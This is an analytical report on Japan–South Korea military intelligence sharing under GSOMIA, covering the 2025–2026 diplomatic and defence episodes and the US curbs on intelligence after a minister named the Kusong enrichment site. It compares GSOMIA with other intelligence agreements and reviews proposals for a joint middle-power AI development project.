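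The ministry reprimanded LY again on 31 July 2026 over a different leak. Treenod, which develops and runs the LINE Games app, had sent about 8.03 million items of user data to an analytics company over four years without LY's approval, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of Specified User Information* (2026). In its letter, the ministry told LY to supervise its partners better but made no request about ownership. This is consistent with the ministry's explanation that it had raised ownership in 2024 because Naver was both contractor and owner, but it does not show how the ministry would have treated a Japanese company in Naver's position.

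## New governments and American limits on intelligence, 2025 to 2026

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president on 4 June. Tokyo had reason to worry about both his party and his own record. The Democratic Party had governed in 2019 when Seoul gave notice that it would end GSOMIA. Lee had opposed signing the agreement in 2016, when he was mayor of Seongnam, and described Japan as militarily hostile. As opposition leader in 2022, he denounced a naval exercise with Japan and the United States as an extreme pro-Japanese act.

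As president, Lee kept both GSOMIA and Yoon's plan for compensating forced labourers. Before he visited Tokyo in August 2025, he told a Japanese newspaper that South Koreans found the 2015 and 2023 settlements hard to accept, but that overturning the state's promises would be undesirable. He kept this policy after Sanae Takaichi, a conservative nationalist, became Japan's prime minister that October. The two leaders met in her home prefecture of Nara in January 2026 and in his home town of Andong in May. In Manila on 17 November they agreed to cooperate more on energy and supply chains, though Seoul named no projects or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea and Japan Agree to Deepen Energy and Supply-Chain Ties* (2026).

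Two weeks later the central banks extended a $10 billion currency swap, which lets a country short of foreign currency borrow it in exchange for its own. Yonhap's *Seoul, Tokyo formally sign 3-year extension of $10 bil. currency swap deal* (2026) notes that an earlier swap reached $70 billion in 2011 and expired in 2015. The extended swap runs until November 2029, so the two countries do not have to reconsider it every year as they do with GSOMIA.

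### The refuelling quarrel of November 2025

The first public quarrel between the two militaries under Lee was over refuelling a South Korean aerobatic team. The air force's Black Eagles planned to stop at Naha Air Base in Okinawa to refuel in early November 2025, on their way to an air show in Dubai. Japan's air force had never refuelled South Korean military aircraft. Japan withdrew its permission after learning that the team had trained near Dokdo in October, Ryall reported in the South China Morning Post.

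Alert 5's *South Korea's Black Eagles to miss Dubai airshow* dates the flight to 28 October. Japan protested, and South Korea replied that the team had been doing routine preparation for the show. Some Japanese officials argued that the public would not understand if Japan went ahead. The team missed the show because the two sides had not found a solution by 6 November, the last day it could leave.

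South Korea responded by pulling its military band out of a festival in Tokyo, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean military band backs out of Japan’s Self-Defence Forces festival* (2025). It also withdrew from a naval search-and-rescue exercise planned for that month. The exercise mattered more because the two navies had stopped holding it after the 2018 radar dispute. Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls out of joint search and rescue exercise* reported that a Japanese defence official had called its return "a symbol of strengthened cooperation".

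Each side had cancelled something the other would notice but could easily do without. Neither government publicly threatened GSOMIA. The timing may have helped, because the August deadline for giving notice had passed, and leaving the pact a year later would have been a slow response to a cancelled refuelling stop.

The two sides repaired the damage in under three months. After a telephone conversation in late December, South Korea asked for fuel again, this time for a trip to a defence exhibition in Saudi Arabia (Financial News, 2026). The Black Eagles needed the stop mainly because of their aircraft's limited range (Adnkronos, *Japan to Refuel S. Korean Air Force Jets at Naha Air Base*, 2026). They landed at Naha on 28 January 2026 and met their Japanese counterparts, Blue Impulse. Japan's Ministry of Defense described this as the first exchange between the two units (*Welcoming ROKAF Black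 Eagles to Naha Air Base*).

Two days later the defence ministers, Ahn Gyu-back of South Korea and Shinjiro Koizumi of Japan, met in Yokosuka. They agreed to visit each other every year and to hold the rescue exercise after all. The islets remained in dispute. In February Seoul protested against a Japanese government event about them, according to Reuters' *South Korea and Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal* (2026).

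### The rescue exercise and the talks on AI

The two navies held their search-and-rescue exercise on 7 June 2026, and both governments described it as the first in about nine years. Adnkronos' *Japan-S. Korea Defense Drill Unlikely to Take Place This Month* (2025) mentioned a joint drill in November 2024, but that was presumably a different kind, because the same news service later called the June exercise the first in more than eight years.

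Koizumi went to South Korea on 27 June, the first Japanese defence minister in 11 years to visit for bilateral talks. He flew to the Black Eagles' base in Ahn's helicopter and sat in the cockpit of one of the team's aircraft. The ministers met at the ministry in Seoul the next day, for the sixth time by Koizumi's count.

Park (2026), in *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI*, reported that the countries would cooperate in developing artificial intelligence for defence. In the joint statement quoted in the article, however, the ministers agreed only on "continuing discussions on cooperating in cutting-edge technology sectors, including AI". The plan had barely advanced since January, when the ministers agreed that officials would "explore cooperation" in AI, unmanned systems and space (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January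 30, 2026*, 2026). Neither meeting produced a project, a budget or an agreement to share data.

Koizumi's own account, in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Sunday, June 28, 2026* (2026), is also modest. He spoke of "exchanging views" on AI and other advanced technology, and said the two countries would discuss cooperation on defence equipment now that Japan had changed its policy on transferring it abroad. Such talks require little commitment and can lead to something larger, but after five months the two ministers had mainly agreed to continue them.

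Koizumi also said that he and Ahn had exchanged "views and information" about a joint flight by Chinese and Russian bombers the day before. He did not say whether any of it was classified. If it was, it would have had to be shared under GSOMIA, because TISA is limited to North Korea. Even so, his openness about the exchange is notable, because earlier South Korean governments had taken care to present military cooperation with Japan as directed only at North Korea.

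### A supply agreement that Lee called necessary and difficult

Japan also wanted to revive ACSA, the agreement on exchanging military supplies that the two governments had abandoned in 2012. Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean daily, explains in *대북 억제 위해 ACSA 원하는 일본… 협력 물꼬부터 터야* (2026) that Japan expects the United States to do less in the region and South Korea's forces to take on more responsibility. In a Korean crisis, Japanese and South Korean units might then have to supply each other directly.

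The ministers discussed the agreement in Singapore in May. On 8 June Lee told a press conference that there was a practical need for it but that Koreans would find it emotionally difficult to accept. The statement of 28 June did not mention it. A Japanese defence official said Tokyo was "fully aware of the circumstances in South Korea" and implied that the ministers had not discussed it at length, according to Adnkronos' *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Pledge Efforts to Enhance Exchanges*. In July the South Korean government still maintained that it was not reviewing an agreement.

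With his remark, Lee let Tokyo know not to expect a signature soon, but he may also have been starting to prepare the public. He was at least more open than Lee Myung-bak's cabinet, which approved GSOMIA in secret in 2012. The refuelling quarrel is a useful but slightly misleading example for supporters of ACSA. Such agreements set the procedures and payment for supplies and usually let each side refuse a request, so Japan could probably have turned the Black Eagles away even with an ACSA in force.

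### GSOMIA's quiet renewal

Neither government announced that it had given notice of termination by the 24 August 2026 deadline, so GSOMIA would have renewed automatically on 23 November for an eleventh year.

The renewal is more informative than its lack of ceremony suggests, because Japan and South Korea had two quarrels over history in August 2026. On the 12th, South Korea's Supreme Court issued another final judgment against Nippon Steel. Koizumi also visited Yasukuni that month, the Tokyo shrine that honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. Seoul criticised the visit, and Koizumi then did not attend an annual defence forum in Seoul in September. His vice-minister went instead and met his South Korean counterpart, as Yonhap's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026) reported. Ahn and Koizumi spoke by video again on 15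 September, according to Yonhap's *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, Japan agree on defense cooperation* (2026).

The court ruling and the quarrel over history just before the deadline resembled the events of 2019. The main difference was that Japan had not restricted trade, so Seoul had no comparable economic measure to answer. Lee also had good reason to avoid a fight that would bring American officials to Seoul again, because his government was already in a dispute with Washington over intelligence.

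### The naming of Kusong

That dispute began on 6 March 2026, when Unification Minister Chung Dong-young, who was responsible for relations with the North, named Kusong in parliament as one of North Korea's uranium enrichment sites. Kusong is in the country's northwest. Enriched uranium can fuel nuclear weapons, so analysts use the number and size of enrichment plants to help estimate how many bombs the North could build. Unconfirmed reports had already mentioned the site, but neither Seoul nor Washington had officially acknowledged it.

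According to Teo (2026), in *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains*, Washington regarded Chung's remark as a leak of intelligence it had shared, and in early April it notified Seoul that it would restrict satellite intelligence on North Korea.

One reason to punish an ally for revealing a place name is that the disclosure can help North Korea protect its secrets. If the North learns that foreign analysts have identified a plant, it can move equipment under cover, schedule deliveries for times when satellites are not overhead, or look for an informer. A minister's statement is also more useful to the North than a press report, since it suggests that a government with access to secret evidence believes the report.

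In June the United States had the NIS, South Korea's main intelligence agency, excluded from a meeting with Japan and South Korea on North Korean cyber threats, even though the remark had come from a minister outside the agency. South Korean foreign ministry officials still attended, so the three-way cooperation continued. Chung later said Washington believed that shared intelligence had been passed to him and that he had then leaked it. If that was Washington's view, American officials may have blamed the NIS for how it handled the material as well as Chung for disclosing it.

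### What the October audit revealed

Much of the detail emerged during the National Assembly's annual audit of government agencies. On 8 October the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged Washington was withholding some intelligence, and the NIS admitted it had missed the June meeting. The next day a senior American official said Washington expected Seoul to "uphold" the standards of the alliance.

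It was harder to establish how much intelligence South Korea had lost. Kim (2026) reported for the broadcaster SBS on 10 October, in *U.S. North Korea Intelligence Sharing Limited to Missiles... Effectively Blocked*, that the United States now shared intelligence only on missiles. The NIS called the report completely untrue. According to Yonhap's *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (2026), the agency said that the allies still shared intelligence on North Korea's conventional forces, cybersecurity and counterintelligence, and that the total volume from the United States had not fallen.

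The NIS had an interest in playing down a dispute that involved its own conduct. Volume is also a poor measure of the loss, because the United States could send as many reports as before while withholding the few satellite images that South Korea most needed. But according to both the SBS report and the denial, intelligence on missiles was still arriving, so the limits probably did not interrupt the missile-warning link that the three countries had opened in 2023.

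The Joint Chiefs chairman said the restrictions had not affected South Korea's military readiness. This is plausible, because images of an enrichment plant matter more for long-term estimates of the North's arsenal than for detecting an attack. But the timing was bad, as a landmine had injured three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarised Zone on 21 September, and North Korea fired ballistic missiles on 12 October and cruise missiles two days later.

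The audit also showed that the dispute had reached the top of both governments. Kang Kyung-wha, the foreign minister during the 2019 crisis and now ambassador in Washington, confirmed that the Americans had raised their concerns when the two countries' foreign ministers met on 18 September. South Korean media reported that NIS staff faced visa delays for postings in Washington, which the agency attributed to tighter American entry procedures.

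### The minister's defence

Chung insisted that he had leaked nothing and had learned about Kusong from public sources. *Unification minister rejects blame for US alliance tensions* (Park, 2026) quotes him as arguing that he first named the place at his confirmation hearing in July 2025, when he was still a legislator. He thought the Americans had overlooked this, and said that "even the U.S. can get the facts wrong."

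If Chung named Kusong before he could see classified reports as a minister, that is strong evidence that he didn't learn of it from American intelligence shared with his ministry. The March remark could still have been harmful, because North Korea can learn more from a serving minister's statement in parliament than from a legislator repeating the same rumour. Washington could reasonably object to the minister's remark even if the earlier one was innocent, though the offence would then be confirming the information rather than leaking it.

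On 29 October the NIS director, Lee Jong-seok, told the National Assembly's intelligence committee that the minister's disclosure had triggered the restrictions (Kim, 2026, *US curbed intel sharing over Seoul’s disclosure of North Korean nuke site*). His account contradicted Chung's explanation of why Washington had acted, but did not establish where Chung had learned about Kusong. Officials also disagreed about how serious the problem was and how close it was to being solved (Oh, 2026, *South Korean officials can’t agree on why US curbed intel sharing*). Their accounts were hard to check because Washington kept its demands private.

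Two scholars offered broader explanations in Park (2026), *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift*. Nam Sung-wook of Sookmyung Women's University thought Washington personally distrusted Chung and the NIS director, both of whom critics called too conciliatory towards North Korea. Jun Bong-geun of the Korea National Diplomatic Academy saw an alliance becoming more equal, with friction as both sides adjusted. Nam's explanation fits the exclusion of the NIS better. Jun's helps more in explaining that year's wider quarrels over tariffs, South Korean investment in the United States and an American request for help in securing the Strait of Hormuz. Those quarrels alone would not explain why Washington restricted satellite intelligence on the North.

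### New officials and a near-return to normal

Nam had said in October that replacing the two men could ease the tension, but that President Lee was unlikely to do it. In November Lee nominated Hong Ihk-pyo, his former secretary for political affairs, to replace the unification minister, and Kang Kum-sil, a former justice minister, to replace the head of the NIS. He also named a new foreign minister, Lim Woong-soon.

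*Seoul expect US intelligence sharing to ‘fully normalize’* (Ji, 2026) reported on 4 December that a senior foreign ministry official expected sharing to return fully to normal soon. Three days later, a presidential official said of the limits, "Most have been lifted, as far as I know", according to *US intelligence sharing with South Korea nearly back to normal* (IANS, 2026). *South Korea says intelligence-sharing restrictions with US have eased, News1 reports* (Reuters, 2026) carried a similar statement from the Blue House. All three statements came from the South Korean side.

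JoongAng Ilbo, a South Korean daily, reported that the change of officials had helped. The government denied it, and the foreign ministry official pointed out that Washington had noted progress before Lee announced the new cabinet. That timing counts against a connection but does not rule it out, since Seoul could have told the Americans privately what it planned. Any South Korean president would also want to avoid the impression that Washington had chosen his ministers. The intelligence agencies had been negotiating for months, so the talks and the nominations may both have contributed.

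### Whether Japan could make up the loss

A direct link with Japan should have helped Seoul cope with the American limits. With TISA alone, a quarrel with Washington could have cut off both American and Japanese intelligence at once. Under GSOMIA, Seoul could ask Japan for Japanese satellite pictures of Kusong, and Japan could send them.

No government has said whether this happened. Ahn and Koizumi held a 35-minute video call on 8 April, around the time the restrictions began. They discussed Iran and North Korean missile launches, and Koizumi thanked South Korea for flying Japanese nationals out on its military aircraft, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Video Conference* (2026). The press release does not mention the American limits. The call shows that the two ministries were in contact, as they hardly were in early 2019, but it is not evidence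 that Japan supplied anything extra.

Japan could have helped only in part. Enrichment takes place indoors, so satellites mostly record indirect signs such as new buildings, vehicles and cooling equipment. Japan's satellites can photograph these, and so can those South Korea has launched since 2023. But the United States has many more satellites and can combine their images with intercepted communications and other sources. Japan would also have needed Washington's permission to pass on American material, so it could have freely shared only what it had collected itself.

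Japan also had reasons to hesitate. If Washington was right about the leak, Japanese secrets might be no safer in Seoul than American ones. Replacing the withheld American intelligence would also have undercut the United States, Japan's only treaty ally, while Washington was trying to make a point. In June Japan attended the cyber meeting from which the United States had excluded the NIS. The Japanese link probably still gave Seoul some independent information but replaced little of what Washington withheld.

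Friction with the United States may still have pushed Seoul towards Tokyo. Cha's theory predicts that two quasi-allies will move closer when they doubt the ally they share. South Korea was improving relations with Japan in 2026, so that year fits the prediction better than 2019 did. But the ministers had agreed in January on yearly visits and the rescue exercise, before Chung spoke about Kusong. An energy crisis gave both governments another reason to cooperate. Doubts about Washington may have strengthened a policy Lee had already chosen.

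### A suspected leak and a political dispute

The 2019 dispute threatened an agreement but not the exchanges under it, and the 2026 dispute did the opposite.

| | Japan and South Korea, 2019 | United States and South Korea, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Japan's export controls, which followed the forced-labour rulings | A minister's suspected leak of shared intelligence |
| Who acted | South Korea, by giving notice | The United States, by withholding intelligence |
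| What happened to the agreement | It came within six hours of expiring | It stayed in force |
| What happened to the intelligence | Japan and South Korea went on exchanging it | Seoul lost some satellite intelligence for about eight months |
| What eased the dispute | American pressure and an offer of trade talks | Months of talks between agencies, and perhaps new officials |

The American action was closer to how these agreements are meant to work than South Korea's 2019 notice was. A supplier that suspects a leak can share less, which gives officials on the other side a reason to be careful, and can gradually resume sharing as trust returns. South Korea's notice had nothing to do with how Japan had protected shared secrets, so better protection could not have resolved the dispute.

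But the American method has a serious weakness, because the supplier decides for itself whether a leak has occurred and need not publish its evidence or give the recipient a hearing. If Chung was telling the truth about his source, South Korea lost intelligence for months because of a mistake it had no formal way to correct.

Outside help was also harder to find in 2026. Washington could press Seoul in 2019 because South Korea depended on it for protection. This time Washington was the aggrieved party, so Seoul had no stronger ally to turn to, and Japan was in a poor position to mediate because it also depended on the United States.

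## Whether other intelligence agreements are as easily shaken

Japan and South Korea have each signed many other intelligence agreements, and as far as the public record shows, none came as close to ending in a political quarrel as GSOMIA did in 2019. South Korea had 24 others by President Lee Myung-bak's count in 2012, and Japan's partners include the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. GSOMIA's history is therefore not enough on its own to show that intelligence agreements are fragile.

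### South Korea's agreement with Canada

South Korea's first agreement with Canada, the *Agreement on the Exchange and Protection of Classified Military Information* (Government of Canada, 1999), took effect on 11 August 1999 and lasted almost 27 years. It ended only because the two governments replaced it in June 2026 with the *Agreement on the Protection of Military and Defence Classified Information* (Government of Canada, 2026).

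Like GSOMIA, the replacement needed cabinet approval in Seoul but no vote in the National Assembly. The Financial News' *South Korea–Canada military secrets protection pact approved by State Council* (2026) reported the decision alongside an increase in firefighters and new payment limits for online card games. President Lee Jae-myung, who had opposed GSOMIA as a mayor, chaired the meeting. South Koreans who objected to GSOMIA evidently objected more to Japan, or to their government's handling of the matter, than to this type of agreement.

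Even if none of the other 24 agreements ended between 2012 and 2019, that would be only limited evidence that they are durable. The record would cover 24 × 7 = 168 agreement-years. If each agreement had a chance *p* of ending in any given year, the probability of no terminations would be (1 − *p*)^168, which stays above 5 percent as long as *p* is below about 1.8 percent. At 1.8 percent a year, an agreement would have roughly a one-in-six chance of ending within ten years. This calculation uses the same *p* for every agreement, although one with Canada was surely never as likely to end as one with Japan.

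### How the exit terms compare

Unlike GSOMIA, South Korea's July 2009 agreements with Sweden (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Avtal med Republiken Korea om skydd av försvarsrelaterad hemlig information*, 2009) and the United Kingdom (UK Government, *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, 2009) do not come up for renewal every year. Japan's agreement with Canada (Government of Canada, *Agreement on the Security of Information*, 2026) has the same exit terms as GSOMIA. Its agreement with Germany (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Agreement on the Security of Information*) is the hardest of the four to leave.

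| Agreement | Signed | Duration | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan–South Korea (GSOMIA) | 2016 | One year, renewed automatically | Ninety days before the renewal date |
| Japan–Canada | 2025 | One year, renewed automatically | Ninety days before the renewal date |
| Japan–Germany | 2021 | Indefinite | 180 days, but only after the first ten years |
| South Korea–Sweden | 2009 | Five years, renewed automatically | Six months, at any time |
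| South Korea–United Kingdom | 2009 | Indefinite | Six months, at any time |

GSOMIA's one-year term was therefore unusual for South Korea but not for Japan. Japan accepted the same term with Canada six years after South Korea gave notice, so it apparently either did not blame the exit clause for the crisis or did not expect a similar dispute with Canada. The wording may also be a drafting habit, since a 2014 agreement with Australia runs for five years and then renews yearly unless either country gives ninety days' notice (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014).

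The British government printed the agreement's text for Parliament in September 2009 with a note that the agreement was not in force. This is normal for a newly signed treaty, as this one would take effect only after both governments had completed their legal procedures. The Swedish agreement took effect ten days after signature.

Different terms would have changed the course of the 2019 crisis. Under the Swedish or British terms, South Korea could have given notice on any day, so it could have waited to see whether Japan actually removed it from the whitelist. Notice given on 23 August would have taken effect in late February 2020, leaving three more months for talks. Under the German terms, South Korea could not have left on its own before November 2026. It could still have stopped sending Japan intelligence, since none of these agreements obliges a government to share it.

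A ten-year commitment would also have been much harder to sign in 2016, when the opposition already objected to a pact that Seoul could leave after a year. None of the five texts gives a party as loose a right to withdraw as the one South Korea claimed after November 2019.

GSOMIA was ordinary in other respects. All five texts leave disputes to consultation between the two governments, and the British one also bars them from referring a dispute to anyone else. GSOMIA omits South Korea's top classification, but so do the Swedish and British agreements, so Seoul seems to have treated Japan much as it treated other partners at the time, rather than with particular distrust. The 2026 agreement with Canada does include the top level. The British text also excludes information on equipment for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A similar clause in GSOMIA would have cast doubt on whether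 it covered North Korean warheads.

### Defence agreements worldwide

*The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)* (Kinne 2020) catalogues nearly 2,000 bilateral defense agreements from 1980 to 2010, almost 120 of them from the final year. They set the terms for routine work such as training, exercises, weapons research and arms purchases, and contain no promise to defend the other country. The shortest runs for two years, twice as long as GSOMIA's term, and nearly half run for ten years or more. Kinne knew the duration of only about half the agreements, so that share presumably refers to those.

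The data are less helpful on how often agreements end. Kinne recorded terminations but did not report a rate, and had no separate category for agreements that only protect secrets. Kinne treated an agreement as still in force in 2010 if it had no end date or renewed itself indefinitely, and there was no sign that it had ended. The rule is sensible, but it would overstate how long agreements last if governments let some of them lapse quietly. About a third of the entries come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a signing than a lapse.

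One of Kinne's statistical results suggests a reason narrow agreements might run into more trouble. Kinne compared each pair of countries with itself over time. The odds of a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force, were about 70 percent lower in years when a pair had a broad defence agreement, but about 2.7 times as high in years when it had an agreement on a single subject, such as arms purchases or training.

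Kinne did not expect the second result, and suggests that narrow agreements may be more common between countries with a history of bad relations. That can be only part of the explanation, because comparing each pair of countries with itself over time already removes any constant differences between pairs. Perhaps governments choose narrow agreements when relations are too tense for broad ones. Japan and South Korea did something like this when they revived GSOMIA in 2016 and left the supply agreement aside. Kinne offered the analysis as an illustration and made no causal claim, but if the pattern holds, agreements like GSOMIA may seem fragile because of the countries that tend to sign them.

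### Sharing without a supervisor

In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, Walsh argues that how much intelligence governments share depends on how much they fear a partner will cheat. Walsh calls this cheating defection. A supplier can invent intelligence, withhold it or exaggerate the quality of its sources, and a recipient can pass secrets to another country, deliberately or not. Defection is hard to detect because governments hide their sources even from friends, and hard to punish by publicizing it because an accusation may reveal the secret.

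Let *b* be the value of what a supplier of intelligence expects in return, *L* its loss if the partner defects, and *p* the chance of defection. The supplier will share without supervision if *b* > *pL*. If the risk is too great, it can supervise the partner, which takes resources worth *h* but reduces the chance of defection to *q*. Supervision is worthwhile if *b* > *qL* + *h*. Otherwise the supplier keeps the secret. Walsh calls the supervised arrangement a hierarchy. The stronger country interprets the agreement, checks on the weaker one and punishes defection, and gives the weaker one money, protection or intelligence in return.

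Walsh tests the argument on American relations with West Germany and Britain in the early Cold War. American officials had good reason to distrust the Gehlen Organization, the forerunner of West Germany's foreign intelligence service, because of its members' pasts under Nazi rule and the risk of blackmail. They paid much of its budget, demanded accounts of its spending, obtained details of its staff and had US Army intelligence secretly watch it. They supervised Britain much less because its interests were closer to their own. Intelligence sharing with Britain survived the discovery of Soviet spies there, partly because American officials knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the American government too.

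Japan and South Korea have no such supervisor in their direct dealings. Walsh's theory predicts that two wary partners without one will share intelligence only on subjects where their interests agree, and the inequality suggests that they will send mainly material whose exposure would do them little harm. GSOMIA's record is consistent with this, since the known exchanges concerned North Korea and averaged fewer than two a month. TISA fits the theory even better, because each country entrusted its secrets to the United States, on which both depended. So does Washington's decision to withhold intelligence from Seoul in 2026 after a suspected leak.

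Walsh's model is less useful for explaining South Korea's 2019 termination notice, which had nothing to do with leaked or false intelligence. The model does not cover the risk that a partner will use the agreement as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

Walsh's work may help explain why South Korea could threaten to end GSOMIA with little to lose. Partners gain more from sharing when they specialise, for instance when one takes satellite pictures and the other runs agents, but they also lose more if sharing stops. Japan's and South Korea's sensors complemented each other, but neither country had given up its own coverage to rely on the other, and both could turn to Washington. If they had depended on each other more, South Korea would have found GSOMIA much harder to use as leverage.

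Walsh's evidence also has gaps. The United States was the stronger partner in both of the main cases, so they cannot show how two equals would have managed. Walsh counts common security procedures and limits on circulation as elements of hierarchy in the British case, but equals can agree to such rules too. Japan and South Korea adopted several in GSOMIA. The stronger partner may also be the one that leaks. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of Walsh's later book for the CIA's journal, Webb asked whether the WikiLeaks disclosures of American documents might lead partners to distrust Washington.

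Kinne's *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network* finds that shared partners are another source of trust. Governments judge a possible partner partly by its existing agreements with others, so two countries with partners in common find it easier to sign. By this reasoning, Japan and South Korea should trust each other a little more now that each has a new agreement with Canada. Shared partners did not stop Seoul from giving notice in 2019 that it would end GSOMIA, though the most important of them, the United States, did a great deal to reverse that decision.

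### Two ruptures between Australia and Indonesia

Australia and Indonesia have experienced both the loss of an agreement and the loss of the intelligence itself. In December 1995 they signed a security agreement that their leaders had negotiated in secret. Indonesia ended it in September 1999 in anger over Australia's role in East Timor, where Australia was about to lead an international force. They did not sign a replacement, the Lombok Treaty, until 2006. The 1995 agreement was mainly a promise to consult on security, so it is only a partial parallel to GSOMIA, but it shows that neighbours can end such a pact over a political quarrel and take years to replace it.

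The second rupture was directly about intelligence. In November 2013, documents from Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that Australia had targeted the phone of Indonesia's president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, in 2009. Yudhoyono suspended intelligence exchanges, military exercises and joint operations against people smuggling, but the Lombok Treaty stayed in force. In August 2014 the two foreign ministers signed a code of conduct in which each country promised not to use its intelligence services to harm the other's interests, and cooperation resumed.

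Australia and Indonesia took nine months to reach a settlement, which dealt with the original offence and came without pressure from a common ally. The bargain that saved GSOMIA in November 2019 left the underlying disputes unresolved, which helps explain why South Korea kept its termination notice suspended for so long. Middle powers can evidently restore intelligence sharing by themselves, at least when the offending country can promise to stop what it was doing. Japan could have made such a promise about its export controls, but South Korea's government could not have made one about its courts' rulings.

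### What a quiet agreement can hide

People write about GSOMIA because it nearly ended, so judging intelligence agreements by the ones in the news makes them seem more fragile than they are. Counting every agreement still in force makes them seem sturdier than they are, because governments may share almost nothing under some of them. *International Government Cybersecurity Information Sharing Agreements* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 196 agreements involving 116 countries but could not establish how much governments shared. Few of the texts were public, and those were often vague.

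Japan's agreement with Australia, in force since 2013, shows that an agreement can be secure even when sharing is cautious. The Parliament of Australia noted that individual agencies would decide what to share. Manila Bulletin's *Japan, Australia ink landmark security pact* (2022) reported that Australia would probably still have to remove anything from the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, before passing material to Japan. Brad Williams, who has written a book on Japanese intelligence policy, told the paper that Japan had "traditionally leaked like a sieve", though Tokyo had since introduced harsher penalties for leaks.

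Nobody was threatening to end that agreement. Japan and South Korea, by contrast, exchanged intelligence more often in 2019, when GSOMIA was close to collapse, than in the year before. How long an agreement lasts is therefore a poor guide to how much its parties share. Comparing GSOMIA fairly with other agreements would require figures on exchanges, which South Korean officials have occasionally released but most governments keep secret.

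## What a joint AI project would ask of Japan and South Korea

In a joint AI project, governments pool computing power, data, staff or money to train and hold an advanced model together. Such a project would require more of Japan and South Korea than GSOMIA does, because they would have to keep contributing until the training ended. The two countries have no such project, but since late 2025 researchers have urged middle powers to start one. A September 2026 paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested building it around Japan and South Korea.

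### Proposals to pool AI development

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the economic case for a joint project. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and academics from Oxford, RWTH Aachen in Germany and KAIST, a South Korean science university. The paper is about "AI bridge powers", countries that have capable researchers, data and computers but cannot keep pace with the United States and China on their own. It uses an estimate that the United States had computing capacity equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in October 2025, while China had 231,000 and the other six members of the Group of Seven had 79,000 between them.

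Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it rises with each user. They argue that countries could therefore split the training bill and run the finished model on their own machines. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article about the proposal published on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, not counting salaries. They warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and some of the forecasts they cite are much higher.

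Members would also pool data and staff. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to California decades ago, so it is a better guide to whom the project could try to recruit than to how many would come.

The memo lists no members and never names Japan, although the Group of Seven figure includes Japan's computers. When KAIST publicised the memo in January 2026, it gave South Korea, Canada, the UK, Germany and Singapore as examples of bridge powers. Japan's absence from that list may mean little, since these were only examples. In August, Uppsala University (2026) suggested that a small group of countries could begin by sharing costs, access and the main decisions, and admit others later. It also listed European arrangements that would make pooling easier, such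 as free movement of workers and joint research funding, but Japan and South Korea have nothing comparable between them.

The memo offers little on the questions that nearly ended GSOMIA. It advises members to avoid computers in non-member countries, because a foreign host could tamper with the model or cut off access, and it calls for an agreement on trade secrets. It leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them to everyone. It does not settle who would hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. It also does not cover what happens when a member leaves. These omissions are understandable in a short memo meant to win support, but Japan and South Korea would have to address both questions before signing anything.

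Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) focuses more on politics. It cites a June 2026 American order that required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. In response, the paper proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool the work that needs scale and keep control of how they use the results. It recommends concentrating on AI for robots, factories and infrastructure, starting with Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is building models for such machines.

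Under this plan, members would gain access in proportion to what they contributed, make major decisions by supermajority, and commit their governments to buying the products. They could keep their national projects but could not divert shared assets to them. The paper estimates that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years and that available funding sources could supply only tens of billions. A member that stopped contributing would lose its access, but the paper does not explain how the others could take back a model that member had already copied.

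### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The public agreements between Tokyo and Seoul are much more modest. At their August 2025 summit, the leaders decided to expand cooperation in "future industries such as hydrogen and AI", according to the joint statement published by Asia Business Daily (2025). The summary from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2025) also lists ammonia.

Prime Minister Takaichi and President Lee agreed at Nara in January 2026 to deepen cooperation on AI and intellectual property, Asia Business Daily reported. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI (2026) also lists AI among the subjects they mentioned at their news conference. But Takaichi's opening statement, in *Prime Minister Takaichi's Remarks at the Joint Press Occasion with President Lee* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026), covers supply chains, fraud and DNA tests on remains from a coal mine,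 and does not mention AI. Lee was apparently keener than Takaichi to announce the cooperation on AI.

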